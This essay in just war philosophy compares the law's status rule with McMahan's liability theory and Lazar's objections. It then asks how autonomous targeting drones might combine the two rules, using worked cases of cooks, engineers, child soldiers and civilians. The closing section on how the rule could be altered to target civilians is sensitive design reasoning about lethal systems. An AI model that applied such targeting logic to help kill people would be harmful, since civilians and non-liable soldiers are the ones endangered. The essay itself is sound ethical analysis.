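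Barry and Christie conclude that soldiers on opposing sides are sometimes, but not always, morally equal. They mean that blameless soldiers all keep the right not to be killed, whereas Walzer means that all soldiers may kill each other. If many of A's soldiers are like Young, A still may not kill B's soldiers, and B's defensive war becomes harder to justify. The kind of excuse also matters. Barry and Christie accept that duress may not be enough, because a coerced person can know that the act is wrong. So a reasonable belief in the government's story might protect A's cook, but the threat of prison might not.

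### Lazar on why civilians are different

If many of A's soldiers keep their right to life, B needs some other reason why it may attack them but not A's civilians. Lazar argues that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers even when neither group has lost that right. If so, B can sometimes justify killing these soldiers without also justifying killing civilians.

Several differences between civilians and soldiers support the view that killing civilians is worse. Civilians are much less likely to have lost their rights, so someone who attacks them takes a greater risk of killing an innocent person. They are also usually less able to defend themselves. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar adds that attackers typically use civilians' deaths to put pressure on a government, whereas they kill soldiers to remove a threat. Soldiers also partly waive their rights, in effect telling the enemy to stop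 fighting altogether but, failing that, to fight them rather than civilians. And soldiers in a just war often respect other people's rights only by luck, since they would have obeyed orders to fight in an unjust one.

These are differences between typical soldiers and typical civilians, so they have exceptions. B's unarmed cook in a cellar is about as defenceless as a civilian, and Lazar accepts that a soldier's vulnerability can make an attack harder to justify. Lazar also thinks people lose the right to life only if they did something significant enough to fit that fate, such as making a large or blameworthy contribution. Voters and taxpayers have not, but a committed designer of missile guidance units, such as A's weapons engineer, might have. Lazar would still keep the law's absolute ban on targeting civilians, because a clear rule without exceptions prevents more wrongful killing.

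The step from "less wrong" to "permissible" is the weakest part of the argument. Lazar relies partly on how hard it is to accept pacifism in cases such as Kurdish fighters defending Yazidis from genocide. But Lazar criticizes Walzer for assuming that pacifism is false when defending civilian deaths as side effects, and a pacifist could make a similar complaint about Lazar's argument.

Lazar accepts a moderate version of equality between soldiers. If A invaded B and B's counter-attack endangered a town in A, A's soldiers might be permitted to defend the people there, but never to make an attack that served only the invasion.

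### Rebels and illegitimate states

Rosen, in *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, argues that traditionalists become inconsistent when one side has no state behind it. Walzer's defence of equality depends on separating the leaders who choose a war from the soldiers who fight it. In a guerrilla group, as Walzer accepts, the same people may do both. Traditionalists therefore ask whether the group has legitimate authority to wage war, and treat its fighters as equals only if it does. Rosen replies that some states would fail the same test, so if rebels lose equality because they lack authority, the soldiers of an illegitimate regime should lose it too.

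Rosen thinks the contract theory faces this problem too. Benbaji and Statman hold that soldiers are not equally open to attack in wars between states and much weaker non-state groups, because the current rules are unfair to groups that had no say in them. But a war between France and Lebanon, its former colony, would also be very unequal, and powerful states had far more influence over the rules than weak ones. In 2022, Rosen judged that the armed group Hezbollah was more capable than Lebanon's army in nearly every respect. The division between states and non-state groups therefore does not match the inequalities in power and influence that are supposed to explain it.

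This is an objection to how traditionalists apply equality, and it does not show that A's and B's soldiers are unequal. Traditionalists could extend equality to organized armed groups, many of which have leaders who give orders and fighters who follow them. Or they could withdraw equality from the soldiers of illegitimate states, but then an army would have to judge the enemy's government before it knew the moral standing of the enemy's soldiers. One of the main attractions of a status rule is that it avoids such judgements.

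### A moral truth or a good rule?

Walzer's argument, the appeal to consent and the full contract theory are all meant to show that soldiers on both sides are morally equally open to attack. None of them clearly succeeds. Barry and Christie better support a narrower moral claim, which leaves some soldiers on both sides with their rights intact. Lazar's moral claim is mainly about how much worse it is to kill civilians than soldiers.

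The case for equality as a public rule is stronger, because it can hold even if the moral arguments fail. Even if B's soldiers never waived any rights, which would make the contract's fourth premise false, states still have good reason to keep a symmetrical law if the first premise is true. A symmetrical law also makes sense because nearly all soldiers believe that their side is just. A law requiring unjust soldiers to stop fighting would therefore stop almost nobody, and both armies would claim any extra permission given to just soldiers. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Rosen quotes, thinks that equality is plainly false as a principle but worth accepting as a practical rule.

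Henry Shue, another philosopher Rosen discusses, goes further in defending the rule, arguing that the laws of war are morally justified because frightened people with powerful weapons make fewer wrongful mistakes by following them. He compares the laws to Dutch dikes, which let in some seawater because dikes built to hold back all of it would give way. Lazar replies that Shue's argument shows which laws to have, but not what a person ought to do when the law permits a wrongful attack.

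Rosen adds that a rule can be the same for both sides without exposing every soldier to attack. States and armed groups could agree to target people according to their individual responsibility for posing a threat, whether or not the threat was just. Both sentries would probably remain targets under this rule, but both cooks might be spared. If an emergency made these judgements impossible, the parties could return to targeting by status, provided they publicly gave their reasons. The rule would require much more information about each person than a uniform provides, but neither side would have to admit that its cause was unjust.

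## What makes an individual liable to be killed?

Rosen's rule would depend on how responsible a soldier is for a threat, but not on whether the threat is just. In McMahan's theory both matter, and the justice of the threat distinguishes A's cook from B's. McMahan set out the theory in *The Ethics of Killing in War* and expanded it in the book *Killing in War* (2009). In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Lazar (2010) calls the book the high point of just war theory since Walzer, but argues that it cannot give a believable account of whom soldiers may kill.

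### The conditions

McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, describes two ways to justify killing a person. Either the person is liable to be killed, or killing an innocent person is the only way to avert a disaster. In the second case, the killing wrongs the victim but may still be right.

McMahan (2011) also distinguishes liability from desert in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*. What people deserve depends only on what they have done, whereas liability arises only when harm to someone is unavoidable. If B could stop a column of A's soldiers by blowing up an empty bridge, the soldiers would not be liable to be killed, however wicked they were.

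On McMahan's theory, a person is liable to be killed if five conditions hold:

1. Someone who has not lost any rights faces an unjust threat of serious harm.
2. The person is morally responsible for the threat. This requires a capacity for rational choice and self-control, and a voluntary act that could foreseeably contribute to such a threat.
3. The act makes a causal contribution to the threat.
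4. Killing the person is necessary, meaning that it would help to avert the threat and that no less harmful method would do.
5. Killing the person is proportionate to the gravity of the threat and to the person's degree of responsibility.

McMahan calls the last condition narrow proportionality. Wide proportionality covers harm to people who are not liable, such as the farmer delivering potatoes.

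Lazar illustrates narrow proportionality with a man stealing a precious vase. The owner is certain to stop him by breaking a bottle over his head or by rugby-tackling him. The tackle hurts the thief less but leaves the owner bruised. A kick in the shins hurts the thief least but may fail. The owner may use the bottle if the thief is to blame, but should accept the bruise or settle for the kick if the thief is responsible but blameless. McMahan applies the same reasoning to the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq's Republican Guard were well-paid volunteers, whereas many conscripts were in the desert because the regime had threatened them and their families. The coalition could do whatever was necessary to stop the Guard, but it may have had a duty to take extra risks to spare the conscripts.

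Under the theory, a person can be liable to be killed without posing the threat. McMahan imagines a villain who kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to try to kill you. The villain later has an accident and lies helpless on a respirator, unable to call her off. As she approaches, you can shoot her, or you can take the battery that powers his respirator and use it to escape in his electric car. McMahan thinks you should take the battery. The villain is the reason someone has to die, even though he poses no threat himself, and the woman is no more responsible for the threat she poses than a bystander would be.

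Most of these conditions are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* separates debates about a person's agency, such as their beliefs and blameworthiness, from debates about their causal link to the threat. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, denies that a causal contribution is necessary. McMahan also allows some exceptions. He thinks it may be permissible to attack someone who tried and failed to create an unjust threat, if a similar threat then arises independently and nothing else would avert it.

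### Why just soldiers keep their rights

McMahan's first argument against the moral equality of combatants is about the people whom unjust soldiers kill:

1. People have a right not to be killed, and a war does not cancel it.
2. Unless they waive this right, they lose it only by being responsible for an unjust threat.
3. Someone who uses necessary and proportionate force against an unjust attacker does not pose an unjust threat.
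4. B's soldiers are using such force against A's invasion.
5. So B's soldiers keep their right, and A's soldiers wrong them by killing them.

The third premise is the lesson of Walzer's bank robber, and hardly anyone since Hobbes has disputed it.

McMahan raises another problem for the view that soldiers lose their rights by being dangerous. Suppose country A plans to invade country B, whose army is at home, unmobilized, and not planning to fight. B's army threatens nobody, so on this view A's soldiers do wrong if they attack it by surprise. But once B's soldiers take up arms to defend themselves, they become dangerous, and killing them becomes permissible. A could even make its aggression permissible by giving B enough warning to mobilize. One could reply that B's soldiers were always a threat because they would fight if attacked, but the same is true of any civilian who would defend the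 country.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, so the contract theorists try to show that soldiers waive their rights. Others appeal to the duty of A's soldiers to support their country's institutions. McMahan accepts that an official may sometimes have to enforce an unjust law, but not that an official may execute someone known to be innocent. In his view, killing B's soldiers is more like executing an innocent person.

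### Why an unjust aim cannot outweigh the harm

The second argument generalizes Lazar's point about the farmer. It also counts the deaths of B's soldiers, who are innocent in the relevant sense if the first argument is sound:

1. An act of war is permissible only if it does enough good to outweigh the harm.
2. The only goods that count are those that a state may pursue by war. A state may not go to war for economic growth, for instance, so a bombing raid's benefit to the economy cannot help to justify it.
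3. Soldiers without a just cause are not pursuing any such good.
4. So nothing outweighs the harm they do, and their acts of war are impermissible.

McMahan concedes that this version is too strong. Suppose B's soldiers set out to massacre civilians in A to force a surrender. A's soldiers may use force to prevent the massacre if they cannot prevent it by ending their own war. A war that is unjust overall can include a just aim, such as this rescue, but this version assumes that a war has only one aim. McMahan thinks the exception matters little in practice, because no unjust war could consist mainly of rescues.

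Traditionalists need some other way of measuring the good that an attack does. The law measures it by military advantage, but McMahan replies that bringing victory closer is good only if victory is good, so a Nazi soldier could not count a Nazi victory as a good to weigh against anyone's death. Comparing the lives lost and saved on the battlefield does not work either, since most people think soldiers may kill ten enemies, or even a hundred, to save one comrade. Unjust soldiers who appeal to their own survival could usually save themselves by surrendering.

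The argument is persuasive for a plain war of conquest such as A's. It is less decisive for a war with mixed aims, because McMahan does not settle whether an attack that serves both a just and an unjust aim is permissible.

### How much responsibility is enough?

Neither argument shows that B's soldiers may kill *all* of A's. That depends on how responsible a person must be, and philosophers have defended three main answers:

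| Account | A conscript whose government deceived him | A drugged child soldier acting at gunpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: the person must be to blame for the unjust threat | Not liable, if the mistake was blameless | Not liable |
| Responsibility: the person must have chosen to do something that foreseeably risked it | Liable, but to a lower degree | Probably not liable |
| Threat alone: the person must pose the unjust threat | Liable | Liable |

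McMahan's early work required culpability for liability to be killed. According to Lazar, McMahan accepted that many unjust soldiers would then not be liable and that just wars might be impossible in practice. McMahan now requires only responsibility. A driver who takes every care but kills a pedestrian through bad luck is responsible in this sense, because he chose to drive, which foreseeably puts others at risk. A conscript who believes a lie about the war has also chosen to do something that puts others at risk. Even if he is blameless, his choice is part of the reason that someone must die, and McMahan thinks it fairer for him to die than for his victim to die.

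In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls people in this position "minimally responsible threateners". They include people who act under duress, people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will not wrongfully harm anyone, and people with a cognitive impairment. A's cook could belong to the first group and the deceived conscript to the second. A child soldier might belong to the third, or might not be a responsible agent at all. In *Killing in War*, McMahan holds that children can be responsible agents by age eight, so a twelve-year-old who volunteered could be liable to some degree.

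The low threshold has odd results. Lazar describes a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a customer who shows no sign of bad intentions. The customer then uses it to attack a former boss. Because selling guns is risky, the gunsmith is minimally responsible for the attack. If the boss could survive only by using the gunsmith as a human shield, the theory would permit it. Lazar thinks death is far too harsh a consequence for blameless bad luck.

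But requiring only that someone poses an unjust threat is also open to objection, because it would let you shoot the woman with the device in her brain. Many people would accept shooting her, and McMahan admits that forbidding it goes against common sense. His view on the drugged child is equally hard to accept, because it gives a soldier no more right to kill the child in self-defence than to kill a bystander.

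McMahan and Lazar also disagree about how many of A's soldiers are blameless. McMahan thinks that most soldiers fighting an unjust war could discover that it is unjust, and that anyone about to kill strangers has a strong duty to find out. Lazar answers that a government can hide that it provoked the other side, and that even experts disagree about when war is justified, so we cannot expect a nineteen-year-old to judge reliably. Refusing to fight is also morally risky, because if the war turns out to be just, the soldier has failed people he had a duty to protect. Soldiers are often under severe duress as well. Iraqi conscripts, for example, faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf wars.

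### Civilians who fund, arm or vote for a war

If people can be liable for threats that others carry out, some civilians will be liable too. McMahan's main example is the United Fruit Company, whose executives persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organize a coup in Guatemala in 1954. The new regime returned land that the elected government had nationalized from the company to help peasants. McMahan thinks the executives were at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried out the coup. If attacking the executives would have prevented the coup equally well, it might have been better than attacking the soldiers.

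Ordinary citizens also contribute to wars. According to *Just War Theory*, as much as a quarter of the population of a modern industrialized country works in war-related industries. Lazar reports in *The Morality and Law of War* that the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that civilians contribute to threats against particular people by producing goods that armies need in order to fight. These include non-military goods, so the argument covers some farmers and bakers as well as arms workers. Like most revisionists, Fabre would not change the law to match this view.

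Helen Frowe's *Defensive Killing* argues that non-combatants who intentionally contribute to an unjust war lose their right not to be harmed, and that combatants fighting a just war may attack them. A's weapons engineer, who took the job out of conviction, seems to meet this test, but a taxpayer who opposes the war and pays only because the law requires it does not seem to. A voter who chose the government for its health policy is also unlikely to meet it, though one who voted for the invasion is more likely to.

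McMahan is more protective of civilians. He argues that voters and taxpayers may be liable to economic sanctions, but that their responsibility is so slight that killing them would be disproportionate. Soldiers can also seldom tell which civilians are responsible, so they should presume that all civilians are innocent, though they should presume that unjust soldiers are not.

### Lazar's dilemma

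Lazar argues that McMahan cannot make both presumptions, because many soldiers and civilians on the unjust side are equally responsible. Many soldiers contribute very little. The US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of the Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Critics have attacked his methods, although other writers support the basic finding. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of over 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, which means that few of the crew can be directly responsible for a threat to any particular person. Many soldiers also have good excuses, while civilians pay for the war, supply it and support it politically, often without any excuse.

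Any threshold for liability therefore has an unwelcome result. If it is high enough to protect most of A's civilians, it also protects many of A's soldiers. B's soldiers cannot tell which ones, because they would have to know each enemy's history, beliefs, reasons for fighting and connection to a particular threat. A gunner aiming at map coordinates knows none of this. Under such a threshold, B could not fight without killing many people who are not liable, so it should not fight at all. Lazar calls this contingent pacifism, because a just war remains possible in theory.

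If the threshold is low enough to make nearly all of A's soldiers liable, it also makes many of A's civilians liable. Lazar calls this result total war, and gives B's leaders two ways to win:

- A conventional war would kill 20,000 soldiers and civilians on B's side.
- Massive attacks on A's economic, political and social institutions would kill nobody on B's side. They would kill 90,000 civilians in A, of whom 72,000 are adults presumed to be liable and 18,000 are children who are not.

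*Killing in War* does not count harm to liable people as a bad effect when assessing proportionality. On that view, the choice is between 20,000 deaths and 18,000, and B should attack the civilians. The figures are invented, but the example shows that the choice of target can depend on whether slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable.

Lazar thinks that McMahan avoids this only by applying a double standard. McMahan generally requires a high degree of responsibility for a civilian to be liable, but only a small and blameless contribution for a soldier. Lazar also points out that McMahan criticizes Walzer for generalizing about all soldiers, but then generalizes about all unjust ones.

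### Are soldiers more liable after all?

McMahan replies that soldiers and civilians do differ. Soldiers who go armed into a war zone are prepared to kill, and luck often determines whether they have to. They put innocent people at serious risk even if they never fire. The planes on an aircraft carrier could not fly without the support crew's work, and most soldiers in support roles are also trained to fight. A civilian's vote, however, almost never changes an election. Tax is compulsory and pays for many good things, and if contributing to an economy were enough for liability, foreign trading partners would be liable too. McMahan compares the civilian to an ordinary driver in your neighbourhood and the soldier to a driver who plans to run you over if he finds you.

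This reply is convincing for voters and front-line soldiers, but less so for A's cook and A's weapons engineer. Any well-trained engineer can foresee that a guidance unit will help a missile hit someone, and the engineer's contribution may be far larger than the cook's. The reply also assumes that we can compare the sizes of contributions. Frowe notes that recent work by Victor Tadros and Carolina Sartorio casts doubt on this.

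McMahan's appeal to necessity gives civilians more protection. Killing a soldier removes someone who would otherwise fight, but killing a taxpayer removes almost no threat and usually helps only if it frightens other people into giving up. McMahan argues that using a person's death in this way is harder to justify than killing in defence, and may require the victim to be seriously to blame. Most of the 72,000 adults in Lazar's example would then not be liable to that kind of attack. Lazar had argued that terror often works, citing Robert Pape's finding that seven of thirteen completed suicide-bombing campaigns led to significant policy changes. But McMahan's moral objection does not depend on terror failing. Necessity still does not protect the engineer if the army cannot easily replace their skills.

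Degrees of liability might also protect large groups. Suppose a blameless man will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. McMahan thinks he is liable to be paralysed. But if you could leave him the use of his arms by losing a finger, you should. If you can't share the harm, you may owe him some compensation, because he has borne more than his ideal share. McMahan calls this a moral "remainder". If thousands of people are each minimally responsible, the remainders may add up until killing them all is disproportionate. This would protect A's civilians, but it would also protect an army of deceived conscripts, unless the soldiers really are more responsible.

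### Killing without knowing who is liable

Even if most of A's soldiers are liable, B will kill some who are not. Strawser, in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, argues that self-defence carries the same risk. If a stranger runs at you with a knife, you may defend yourself even though you do not know his history or whether he is in his right mind. In war, a soldier also needs evidence that his cause is just, which a Polish soldier had in 1939. Strawser thinks that war involves more uncertainty than self-defence, but not a different kind. The comparison works much better for close combat than for artillery, because the stranger is visibly attacking you, while artillery can kill soldiers who are not attacking anyone, such as A's cook.

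McMahan supposes that 95 per cent of the unjust soldiers in some war are liable. A just soldier who reasonably believes this may be permitted, on that evidence, to shoot a stranger in enemy uniform. McMahan adds that harmless soldiers share responsibility for being shot by mistake because they chose to look dangerous, and that they draw fire away from their comrades. *Just War Theory* answers that most just soldiers are also blamelessly responsible for looking like legitimate targets to the other side, so this argument threatens to restore the equality that McMahan rejects. The 95 per cent figure is also only a supposition, and Lazar disputes how many soldiers are liable.

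McMahan also argues that the deaths of non-liable soldiers can count as side effects. If a pilot bombs 99 enemy soldiers and a civilian standing among them, the civilian's death is a side effect. He thinks this remains true if the enemy has put the civilian in uniform, and even if a helicopter crew shoots all 100 people one at a time, since the civilian's presence does nothing to further the crew's aim. Lazar had already rejected an earlier version of this idea, arguing that someone who aims at a man's head and fires intends to kill him. That seems true of the helicopter crew. McMahan accepts that the gunner intends to kill the person who is in fact a civilian, but says the gunner has made a reasonable mistake about who that person is, and so does not violate the rule against intentionally killing the innocent.

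Other philosophers argue that all unjust soldiers are liable because they are complicit in what their army does, even if they contribute nothing. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar objects that this comes close to saying that people lose their right to life by being members of the army, and that many civilians would be complicit too. Some philosophers accept one side of the dilemma. Lazar describes Frowe as accepting weaker protection for civilians, and David Rodin and Larry May as accepting a form of contingent pacifism.

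The remaining reply is that B may kill some people who are *not* liable, as a lesser evil. Killing them would wrong them, but an unjust conquest would be much worse. Lazar notes in *A Reply to McMahan* that until recently McMahan confined this justification to unusual catastrophes, which just wars do not typically aim to avert. Extending it to ordinary wars would let B fight an army of blameless conscripts without claiming that they had lost their rights. But the same reasoning could justify killing civilians if that would prevent the conquest with less harm. To rule this out, revisionists could adopt Lazar's view that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers even when neither group is liable, but they would then rely partly on the distinction between soldiers and civilians that their theory was meant to replace.

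## Where do the two rules disagree, and can one system obey both?

Revisionists disagree about how high the threshold for liability should be, so comparing their view with the law requires two liability rules. The strict rule permits an attack only on someone who is to blame for an unjust threat and contributes significantly to it. The lenient rule requires only responsibility in McMahan's minimal sense and a small contribution. ("Strict" here means that the rule permits few attacks, unlike "strict liability" in law, which means liability without fault.) Under both rules, killing must also be necessary and proportionate.

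Suppose for now that A has no just cause for war and that every system has this information. Who could supply that judgement is a separate problem.

| Attack | Status rule | Strict liability rule | Lenient liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's drone fires on B's sentry | May attack | Must not attack | Must not attack |
| B's drone fires on A's conscript cook | May attack | Must not attack | May attack, but B should accept some risk to spare the cook |
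| B's drone fires on A's weapons engineer at home | Must not attack | May attack if the engineer is to blame for backing the invasion and A cannot easily replace them | May attack if A cannot easily replace the engineer |
| A's strike on B's field kitchen also kills a farmer | May attack if the farmer's death is not excessive | Must not attack | Must not attack |
| B's drone fires on an armed twelve-year-old whom A forced to fight | May attack | Must not attack | May attack as a last resort, if the child is a responsible agent |
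| B's drone fires on A's machine-gunner, who is surrendering | Must not attack | Must not attack | Must not attack |

Both liability rules protect B's sentry, who is defending B against an invasion. With few exceptions, B's soldiers are as off-limits to A's drone as B's civilians are.

In the farmer's case, the law is far from peacetime morality. *Reconnoitering Combatant Moral Equality* points out that in peacetime, people may knowingly cause deaths as a side effect only if the good they do outweighs the harm, counting everyone's interests impartially. Rules that treat invader and defender alike cannot require this, because an invasion would fail the test.

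The status rule does not depend on age, so it treats the twelve-year-old like any other soldier. Barry and Christie think McMahan's threshold for liability is so low that even child soldiers fighting under duress meet it. Almost the only people who fall below it are those who could not foresee any risk, such as a man who presses "send" on his phone without knowing that a villain has wired it to a bomb. A twelve-year-old with a rifle knows that rifles kill, but a drugged child acting at gunpoint might still fall below the threshold. Whether the child is liable therefore depends on the child's state of mind, which a drone's camera will rarely reveal.

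All three rules protect the surrendering machine-gunner, the law because he has surrendered and the liability rules because killing him is no longer necessary. Suppose he surrenders to a small patrol from B that is hiding behind A's lines and cannot guard him. If the patrol lets him go, he will report its position. The law still forbids killing him, but the lenient rule might permit it, since he shares responsibility for the invasion and his death might be the only way to save the patrol.

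### Two kinds of disagreement

In most of the disputed rows, the law permits an attack that at least one liability rule forbids. This is true of nearly every lawful attack that A could make and, under the strict rule, many that B could make. Even the lenient rule protects a few of A's soldiers. McMahan imagines a soldier in an unjust army who deliberately misleads his own side into attacking less important targets. The saboteur wears A's uniform, so B may lawfully shoot him, but McMahan counts him morally as a just combatant because he is doing what an infiltrator from B would do.

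In the engineer's case, by contrast, liability may permit an attack that the law forbids. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port keeps legal protection, although the truck is a lawful target. So do civilians who stand around a depot to discourage an air strike, because the obstacle they create is legal, not physical. The lenient rule may make these people liable if they support A's invasion and know what the ammunition is for. The law also protects medics whatever their motive, but McMahan suggests that a medic who treats a wounded soldier in order to send him back to an unjust war may be partly responsible for what the soldier does next, and so liable to some extent.

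The two rules also treat civilians differently. The law requires B to minimize harm to civilians even when this puts its own troops in more danger. Lazar points out that if some of those civilians are liable, the liability view gives B no such reason to protect them.

If we are unsure which theory is right, we should respond differently to these two kinds of disagreement. When the law permits an attack that liability forbids, a system that follows the law may kill someone who has done nothing to lose their rights. When the law forbids an attack that liability permits, following the law spares someone B could have killed without wronging them. Holding fire in either case may still lead to serious harm, but the system itself does not kill anyone wrongfully or unlawfully.

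### The combined rule

The combined rule builds this caution into the targeting specification. If *s* is the status rule and *l* is the chosen liability rule, the combined rule *c* is:

*c*(*k*) = "may attack" if *s*(*k*) and *l*(*k*) are both "may attack"

*c*(*k*) = "must not attack" otherwise

A system can obey both rules by making only the attacks that both the status rule and the liability rule permit. This is possible because both rules mostly limit killing rather than require it. For example, the law permits an army to shell its enemy's field kitchen, but the army breaks no treaty if it never does so.

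The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war says that philosophers have paid too little attention to what people should do when law and morality conflict. McMahan is an exception. Lazar reports that McMahan holds that soldiers should follow morality when it forbids what the law permits, and follow the law when it forbids what morality merely permits. Under this combined rule, soldiers should obey the prohibition in both cases.

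The combined rule differs from McMahan's view when morality *requires* an attack that the law forbids. McMahan would have soldiers follow morality in that case, but the combined rule still prohibits the attack. A system that applies the rule correctly never makes a forbidden attack, but it may not always do what it ought to.

McMahan thinks the law rarely requires positive action. Lazar replies that it requires constant care to spare civilians, and that military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, often under oath. The duty of care causes no difficulty, since the combined rule spares everyone the status rule spares. The duty to obey orders may be harder to meet. If a commander in B orders an officer to shell the kitchen and the targeting software leaves it off the list, the software breaks no law, but the officer still has a duty to carry out the order by other means.

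There are good reasons for the law to treat both sides alike, but they do not show that a developer has no need to go beyond the law. McMahan helps to explain why in *Laws of War*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an unjust soldier who kills a just one commits murder. The law might still be right to permit these killings if people would violate fewer rights under that law than under any alternative, but permitting a murder for this reason is very different from committing one.

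Lazar's reply to Shue applies here too. Lawmakers may settle for limiting the damage that unjust wars do, but a soldier who knows he is fighting in one should stop. A developer who builds a targeting system for A's invasion is in much the same position. A developer who sells one system to many armies, without knowing which wars they will fight, is more like the lawmaker, although the system still helps to kill particular people.

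The formula leaves one gap. Suppose B wants to destroy an ammunition truck whose civilian driver supports the invasion and whose two guards are secretly sabotaging A's deliveries. The law counts only the driver's death as civilian harm, while the lenient rule may count only the guards' deaths as harm to people who are not liable. The strike could pass both proportionality tests even though neither counts all three deaths. A cautious developer would count all three together, which is stricter than the formula alone.

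### What the rule costs a defender

How much B gives up depends mainly on the liability threshold. Under the lenient threshold, B may still attack most of A's soldiers. It may no longer attack known saboteurs or soldiers who are not responsible agents, and it must sometimes take extra risks to spare conscripts.

This version also avoids the worst practical result of Lazar's dilemma, because the status rule still forbids attacks on the civilians whom a low threshold makes liable. Lazar says that appealing to the law deflects the objection without answering it. He compares this to a utilitarian who answers the charge that utilitarianism could justify slavery by saying that slavery never in fact maximizes utility. The criticism is fair, since the lenient theory still implies that these civilians have lost their rights. It matters less to a developer, because the developer's system never acts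 on that implication.

The strict threshold harms B far more. If deception and threats of prison are good excuses, B's drones must spare much of A's army, perhaps including its armed sentry. A might then win the war and conquer B. Uncertainty about whether its cause is just could restrict B further. Lazar argues that fighting an unjust war is so great a wrong that, on the liability view, people should fight only if they are almost certain their cause is just. If B applied that standard to its drones, it might ground them even though its cause was just.

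B would also be the only side restraining itself. A's drones could still attack any of B's soldiers, and A's commanders would have no reason to adopt a rule that puts them at a disadvantage. The law already requires some one-sided restraint, because B must spare A's civilians even if A attacks B's. But the law lets B fight A's army, and the strict rule largely does not. The philosopher Linda Eggert's proposal of stricter law for machines would make the restraint less one-sided if both sides obeyed it.

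B could reduce its risk of losing by applying the strict rule only to its machines and letting its soldiers follow the law. But the rule would then protect fewer of A's soldiers. The cook, for example, might survive the drone but die in an artillery strike that an officer planned by hand. B's own soldiers might also have to take over dangerous missions from the drones.

Another response is to let B kill people who are not liable when this is the lesser evil. Lazar thinks revisionists should accept such justifications more readily if the alternative is pacifism. An exception for soldiers would let B stop a deceived artillery crew from shelling a town. But if it covered every attack that helped prevent the conquest, the strict threshold would rule out little that the law permits. So the exception would have to be limited to cases where the lives at stake are clear.

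### Why an invader would not use it

A combined rule, applied honestly, would leave A with almost nothing to attack. The few exceptions are cases where B's soldiers do something wrong. McMahan says that a soldier from the unjust side may use violence to stop an opposing soldier who is about to rape a woman in an occupied village. He also imagines an invading army that has met no resistance and then learns that the defenders are preparing a nuclear strike on the invader's largest city. The army destroys the missile site with conventional weapons, abandons the invasion and asks for peace. McMahan is prepared to assume that destroying the site was permissible, although the invasion was not.

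A drone that fires only in these cases is useless for conquest, so A would not field it. A could buy a different drone, remove the liability test or tell the system that A's cause is just. The last option would probably be easiest, since A's government already says this in public and, as McMahan notes, no authority corrects states that declare their unjust wars just.

The combined rule limits what A can gain by lying. If A falsely tells the system that A's cause is just, the rule may permit an attack on B's sentry, but it never permits anything the status rule forbids. Given the same lie, a pure liability rule could permit A to kill B's weapons engineer at home. The combined rule therefore permits a dishonest invader no more than present law does, as long as A leaves the status test in place.

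The rule restrains an honest defender more than a dishonest invader. This is a serious defect, but less so when the supplier keeps control of the system. For example, a company that runs a language model on its own computers could refuse A's requests, and A would have to find or build a replacement. The supplier has no such control over a weapon that A has already bought and can modify.

### Would it weaken the laws that both sides follow?

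According to McMahan, the laws of war are partly conventions that each side has reason to follow as long as the other does. If one side breaks them, the other may no longer have a moral duty to comply, and both lose a valuable limit on violence. A rule that distinguishes just from unjust soldiers might seem to threaten this arrangement, because A's soldiers could reasonably ask why they should respect rules that B's machines apply in B's favour.

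Under the combined rule, B does nothing that the law forbids, so A has no violation to retaliate against. The combined rule also keeps the rules that matter most to an enemy soldier, including protection after surrender. McMahan warns that soldiers who expect punishment merely for fighting in an unjust war may be afraid to surrender, which would prolong the war. B could reduce this danger by using judgements of liability only to decide whom to spare, never as evidence for punishing prisoners.

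Incentives are a harder problem. If A learns that B's drones spare coerced conscripts, it can put conscripts in every depot and claim that it threatened all its soldiers with prison. It might even threaten more of them, since the strict rule would make a depot full of coerced soldiers much harder for B to attack. A similar problem arises when civilians shield military targets. The law does not make those targets immune, but it requires the attacker to take the civilians' deaths into account.

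The lenient rule creates less of an incentive, because duress reduces a soldier's liability without removing it. A could still gain from using drugged children, whom the rule may protect completely. B would then have to choose between rewarding A's abuse of the children and killing them.

### Duties to protect one's own people

The combined rule treats holding fire as the safe choice, but B has duties to the people behind its lines. Lazar argues that soldiers have natural duties to protect their comrades and country, as well as duties from their role and oath. If B's drone spares one of A's artillery crews and the crew then shells a town, the fact that the drone killed nobody does not excuse B.

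These duties do not usually permit killing a bystander to save a friend, and joining an army does not change that. The objection is therefore weak when B would be killing someone harmless, but much stronger in the case of the artillery crew. Barry and Christie would let peacekeepers kill a few deceived soldiers to save a larger number of villagers. A combined rule without a lesser-evil exception would stop B's drone from doing the same.

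The duty to protect can also conflict with the status rule. Suppose A is about to launch missiles at a city in B, and only the weapons engineer can finish the missiles' guidance units in time. If the engineer is liable, B's soldiers may be morally required, not merely permitted, to kill the engineer. Lazar uses this kind of argument against McMahan, who needs the law to stop soldiers from attacking liable civilians but thinks moral requirements override the law.

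McMahan gives two reasons for obeying the law. Obeying it spares soldiers from making moral judgements in terrible conditions, and one side's violations encourage violations by others. Lazar answers that if morality can ever override the law, soldiers still have to judge whether each case is an exception. The second reason doesn't apply to violations that stay secret or that the enemy can't respond to. Acting on it also requires soldiers with a just cause to risk their lives because of a guess about what other people will do.

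Both of McMahan's reasons are stronger for software than for soldiers. A developer can consider possible exceptions in advance and decide that none is safe enough to include, so the system doesn't have to judge them during an attack. A violation is also less likely to remain a single secret act, because thousands of drones may run the same rule. But B's system will not carry out the attack even in the rare case where killing the engineer is required. B's commanders could still order the attack by other means, but they would have to break the law themselves and be held responsible for it.

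### Could a rule for sparing soldiers be used to target civilians?

To apply the combined rule, B needs software that can estimate who is responsible for the war. The same software could help B find civilians to kill. If B changed "and" to "or" in the specification, the system would be permitted to attack anyone either rule allows it to attack, including A's cook and A's engineer. B could also drop the status test and keep only the liability test.

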